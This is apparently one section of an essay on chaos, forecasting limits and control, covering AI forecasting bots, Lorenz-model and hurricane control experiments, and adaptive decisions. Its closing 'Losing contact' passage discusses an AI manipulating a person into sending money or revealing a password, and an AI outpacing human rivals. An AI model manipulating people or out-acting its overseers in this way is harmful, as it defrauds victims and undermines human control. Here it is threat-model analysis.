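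Their prediction has held so far, since the best bots have tied with the best people without clearly beating them. The tie is much weaker evidence for their explanation, because bots that were going to overtake people would also have to match them first. The bots went from 18% behind the professionals to almost level in about a year. Astral Codex Ten proposes waiting to see whether the bots stop improving near the human level, and expects a decisive answer by about mid-2028. The change between the spring and summer tournaments was too small to show either a plateau or further progress.

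Forecast scores don't show how much of the error comes from chance and how much from ignorance. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over many events with a true 9% chance, even a perfect forecaster who always says 9% will average 0.082. A less informed forecaster could get the same score on events that were almost fully determined in advance. EconoTimes reports in *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* that, in a study of about one million forecasts, events generally happened about as often as the crowds predicted, although the forecasts were biased in some important areas. The study has the same limitation, because crowds can achieve this without knowing everything that was knowable.

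Dominus's figures suggest that market crowds leave some avoidable error. On 57 questions, the superforecasters' average squared error (Brier score) was 0.083, about a sixth lower than the market's 0.100, even though the market's probabilities included up to ten days of extra news. The sample is small, but the gap is hard to explain if the market was already at the limit. On a larger set of 3,175 questions, the market's squared error fell by 9% over those ten days as news arrived. Some of that news may have been available earlier to someone who looked harder, and some may have concerned events that had not yet happened when the ten days began.

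The tournament results are less informative about Barak and Edelman's claim that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, because the tournaments cover months and the claim is about years. AI Impacts, which partly disagrees with them, points out that length of time alone is the wrong measure, since Jupiter's position in a thousand years is easier to predict than the weather next month.

AI forecasters readily answer long-range questions. Alexander asked two of them whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and they gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement shows that they reason alike, but all three could be wrong. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) lists as an open problem how quickly AI's success declines on less traditional kinds of question. Bots have matched professional forecasters on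 Metaculus only since 2026, so nobody can score five-year forecasts from bots this good until about 2031.

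## Can an agent get round the limit by acting instead of predicting?

An agent can often control a chaotic system far beyond the forecast horizon if it can measure the system repeatedly and act on it quickly. Chaos limits an agent much more if the agent has to fix its whole plan in advance, or if its actions are too weak to outweigh other disturbances.

### Catching the ball

The limit of about 12 bounces in pinball applies to a ball that nobody touches, but players have flippers. According to Heninger, professionals use them to catch the ball and aim it up a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the board where the ball's path is chaotic, so each shot needs only a short forecast.

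Even so, Heninger concludes that nobody can plan to succeed consistently at a game they can't predict. A critic on LessWrong replied that professional players disprove this, because predicting a ball and moving it well are different skills. Another reader accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion, citing a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop only because they get tired.

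The two sides agree on most of the facts. Chaos affects which shots professional pinball players choose, as Heninger says, but it doesn't limit them to low scores. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board. The critic adds that an agent concerned only with the score could steer the ball with a magnet or open the machine and reprogram it.

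### Holding a number at two-thirds

Players can also control a system inside its chaotic region. Lorenz's rule doubles a number and, if the result is above 1, subtracts it from 2. The rule leaves two-thirds unchanged, because doubling it gives four-thirds, and 2 minus four-thirds is two-thirds. But this balance is unstable, so a number that starts a thousandth away from two-thirds is more than a tenth away after seven steps.

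Suppose a controller can measure the number at each step, with an error of at most η, and then nudge it slightly. If the number is within η of two-thirds after one nudge, the next step can double that gap to at most 2η. A nudge of at most η towards two-thirds is then always enough to bring the number back within η. If the nudges were limited to less than η, the number could be 2η away and would then move further away at each step.

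With an instrument accurate to a thousandth, the controller can therefore keep the number within 0.002 of two-thirds for a million steps. Forecasting an untouched number that far ahead would require knowing its starting value to about 300,000 decimal digits. The controller still needs new information at every step, but it can collect that information as it goes, using an instrument that gives only three digits at a time.

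If errors grow by a factor a between corrections, the smallest nudge guaranteed to work is (a − 1)η. The same formula applies to a system that changes continuously, as long as it stays close to the balance point.

| Time between corrections, in doubling times | Smallest nudge guaranteed to work |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 times the measurement error |
| 1 | Equal to the measurement error |
| 3 | 7 times the measurement error |
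| 10 | 1,023 times the measurement error |

In the last row, the agent would need nudges larger than the whole range from 0 to 1, even with an instrument accurate to a thousandth. The critic on LessWrong made the similar but more general point that fast reactions, good predictions and strong actions can partly replace one another.

### Nudging a system onto a repeating path

Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a general method for controlling chaos in 1990. It works in five steps:

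1. Record the system for a while and find a path that almost repeats. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating paths, but they are unstable, so it never follows one for long.
2. Work out from the recordings how the system leaves this path, and how a small change to some adjustable setting would shift it.
3. Wait until the system happens to pass close to the path.
4. Change the setting slightly, so that the system moves to a position from which it approaches the path by itself.
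5. Measure again on the next pass and make a new correction.

The controller doesn't need the system's equations, because recordings can supply everything in the first two steps. But it must wait for the system to come close to the target by chance. In the two-thirds example, the number typically takes several hundred steps to come within 0.002 of the target, and halving the allowed nudge roughly doubles the wait.

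Control also depends on which constant the agent adjusts. *Controlling Chaos using an Exponential Control* describes attempts to hold Lorenz's three-variable model at an unstable steady state by making small changes to its constants. Some changes to two of the constants worked, but changes to the third, σ, never did. σ multiplies the difference between two variables, which is zero at the steady state, so changing σ has almost no effect there.

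Sometimes an agent only needs to keep the system away from one bad outcome, which can take even less force. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) reduced Lorenz's model to a one-variable rule and added random disturbances of up to 0.080 at each step. The controller had to stop the system from settling into a state it would otherwise end up in. Corrections of at most 0.055 were enough, even though the disturbances could be larger, because the controller only had to move the system to the nearest safe value.

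Engineers use the same principle on machines that are unstable but not chaotic. According to The Conversation's *What is chaos theory*, modern fighter jets are unstable by design, which lets them turn quickly, and their computers constantly make small adjustments to keep them under control.

### Steering Lorenz's models

Lorenz pointed out that if one flap of a butterfly's wings could cause a tornado, another could equally well prevent one. Researchers have since tested this idea on his simplified models.

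The three-variable model circles one of two centres and switches between them at irregular times, on average after about 2.3 loops. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tried to keep it circling the same centre. They treated one run of the model as nature and gave the controller only noisy observations of it. After each set of observations, the controller ran three forecasts about four loops ahead. If any of them switched centres, it nudged the nature run at each of the next seven time steps. It chose the direction of the nudge by comparing a forecast that switched with one that didn't.

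They repeated the experiment 40 times for each size of nudge. Each run lasted 80 time units, or about 107 loops.

| Size of each nudge | Runs that never switched sides |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% |
| 0.03 | 97.5% |
| 0.05 | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.5% |
| 0.3 | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |

A nudge of 0.03 is about 2% of the typical observation error and a tenth of the error that remained after data assimilation. It can be so small because the controller doesn't have to hold the model in one exact state. The controller nudges early, and chaos amplifies a small change about 15-fold on average over four loops. Large nudges did worse partly because many were unnecessary or did not prevent the switch.

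The controller still depended on prediction. Nudges in random directions were ineffective, and it rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than about 2.5 loops. But it could control the system for longer than it could predict it, because it made many decisions in a row. By the horizon formula, a single forecast from the controller's estimate would last about four time units (with a tolerance of 10), yet most of the controlled runs stayed on the chosen side for all 80 time units. A LessWrong commenter's argument that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it is therefore true of each separate decision, but not of a whole run.

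In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used a model with 40 variables arranged in a circle, like weather stations along a line of latitude. They defined an extreme event as a value so high that it occurred about twice a year, and tried to prevent such events for 100 simulated years. They prevented nearly all of them when they used forecasts of at least four days and nudges more than half as large as the error in the estimated state. Observing only half the sites made little difference to the success rate, but observing once a day instead of every six hours clearly lowered it.

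Nudging all 40 sites would be like acting on the weather everywhere at once. When Sun and colleagues nudged only the site where the forecast showed an extreme, they prevented just over 60% of the events. Mitsui, Kotsuki and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom–up approach for mitigating extreme events with limited intervention options*, raised this to 94% with one site at a time and 99.4% with two. Their method ran ten forecasts of an intervention at each of the 40 sites and chose the intervention whose worst outcome was least bad. The improvement came from more computing and somewhat more intervention, without better measurements. However, the nudge at the chosen site was not tiny, at a fifth of the strength of the constant force that drives the model.

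Controllers can also learn from data. In *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026), a kind of neural network controlled an eight-variable version of the same model after the researchers changed the force driving it. The controlled system stayed much closer to its original behaviour than the uncontrolled one.

### From toy models to hurricanes

Long before these experiments, the American government tried to weaken real hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide. Its Project STORMFURY ran from 1962 until the early 1980s. The first results looked promising, but later researchers doubted them. Nobody can rerun a real hurricane without the seeding, so it is hard to tell whether a storm that weakened would have done so anyway.

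In 2002, the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed using computer models to find better interventions. Three years later, he and his colleagues looked for the smallest temperature changes that would have limited the wind damage from Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992. They used 4D-Var, but fitted the trajectory to both the storm's starting state and the outcome they wanted.

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier studies of this kind for assuming that the forecaster knows how the storm will develop without intervention. In the paper's simulation, the controller had to estimate the state of an idealised cyclone from noisy observations. Every hour for three days, it ran 100 one-hour forecasts and removed water vapour from the air near the sea surface where this seemed likely to weaken the storm. Drying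 the air about 250 km from the centre was most useful, and it weakened the thunderstorms around the eye.

Sawada and colleagues tested six versions, each allowing interventions over a smaller area than the last, and the cyclone weakened in all but the most restricted one. The area treated at any one time could be less than 1,000 km², compared with about 100,000 km² in an earlier study of cooling the sea. But drying the air by about half a gram of water per kilogram, over 1,000 km² and a depth of 500 metres, would mean removing roughly 300,000 tonnes of water in an hour. They say they have not shown that such an intervention is feasible, and they did not measure how often it would succeed.

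The simulated storm was also easier to control than a real one would be. The same model produced both the cyclone and the forecasts, so there was no model error. The controller received hourly measurements of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km, with wind errors of only 0.1 metres per second. Sun and colleagues also assumed a perfect model, and they note that their method cannot work if the model fails to predict extremes.

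Real air is also full of disturbances that nobody controls, such as butterflies, cars and chimneys, and if one butterfly could change the weather, so could any of these. A controller therefore has to keep measuring their effects and correcting for them. AI Impacts considers the weather partly controllable, for instance by seeding clouds, but only if the controller adjusts its actions daily.

### When short forecasts are enough

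Someone who can't change the weather can still adapt to it. In *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen found that for people who can adjust their decisions later, short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones, even when adjusting is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a shop changes its number of staff each week to match demand. It loses money in proportion to the square of any mismatch, and changing the number of staff costs

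c × (this week's staff − last week's staff)²

If c is 1 and the shop cares equally about every week, its best staffing level is a weighted average. Last week's staff and this week's demand each count for 38%, the forecast for next week for 15%, and the forecast for the week after for 6%. All later forecasts together count for 3%. If changes cost ten times as much, later forecasts matter more, but their weight still halves about every two weeks.

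Long-range forecasts matter more when a decision is hard to reverse, such as where to build a city or how high to build a dam. Even then, long-run statistics may be enough. The LessWrong critic suggests reducing hurricane damage by ending subsidised insurance for holiday homes on the coast, which would work without predicting the path of any particular storm.

Some plans can't be adjusted once they are under way. A reader of Van Nostrand and Altair's *Quick look applications of chaos theory* wrote a program to design trebuchets, medieval machines that throw stones with a swinging arm and a sling. The program's best design was very efficient but depended on precise timing after several swings of a double pendulum. The reader knew it would never work in real life, because small construction errors would ruin the timing and nobody could correct the arm in mid-swing.

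### Losing contact

The main reply to the critics is that control works only while it continues. If the controller in the two-thirds example stops when the number is a thousandth away from its target, it loses control within about seven steps. AI Impacts says that to control a chaotic system, a controller has to make corrections faster than the system's Lyapunov time, and those corrections have to be of the same kind as the disturbances that chaos amplifies.

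These conditions are especially hard to meet for a human brain. AI Impacts argues that if chaos in the brain amplifies the random motion of atoms, complete control would require atomic-scale inputs at places inside the head more than once a second. However, an AI doesn't need complete control to get someone to send money or reveal a password. A LessWrong commenter concluded that if an AI had to keep intervening to influence someone, a retreat in the countryside would end the influence, but sending money or revealing a password has lasting effects even if contact then ends.

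Other agents can also interfere. In the two-thirds example, suppose a rival moves the number by up to v just after each of the controller's nudges. The next step doubles the rival's push as well, so the controller now needs nudges of up to η + 2v, which is more than twice the rival's largest push. The rival can also choose its pushes at random, so that the controller cannot predict them.

An AI that measured and acted much faster than its human rivals could overcome some of this disadvantage, because it could correct each push before its effects grew. Speed would help it much less where it had to wait for other people to act or for new information to arrive.
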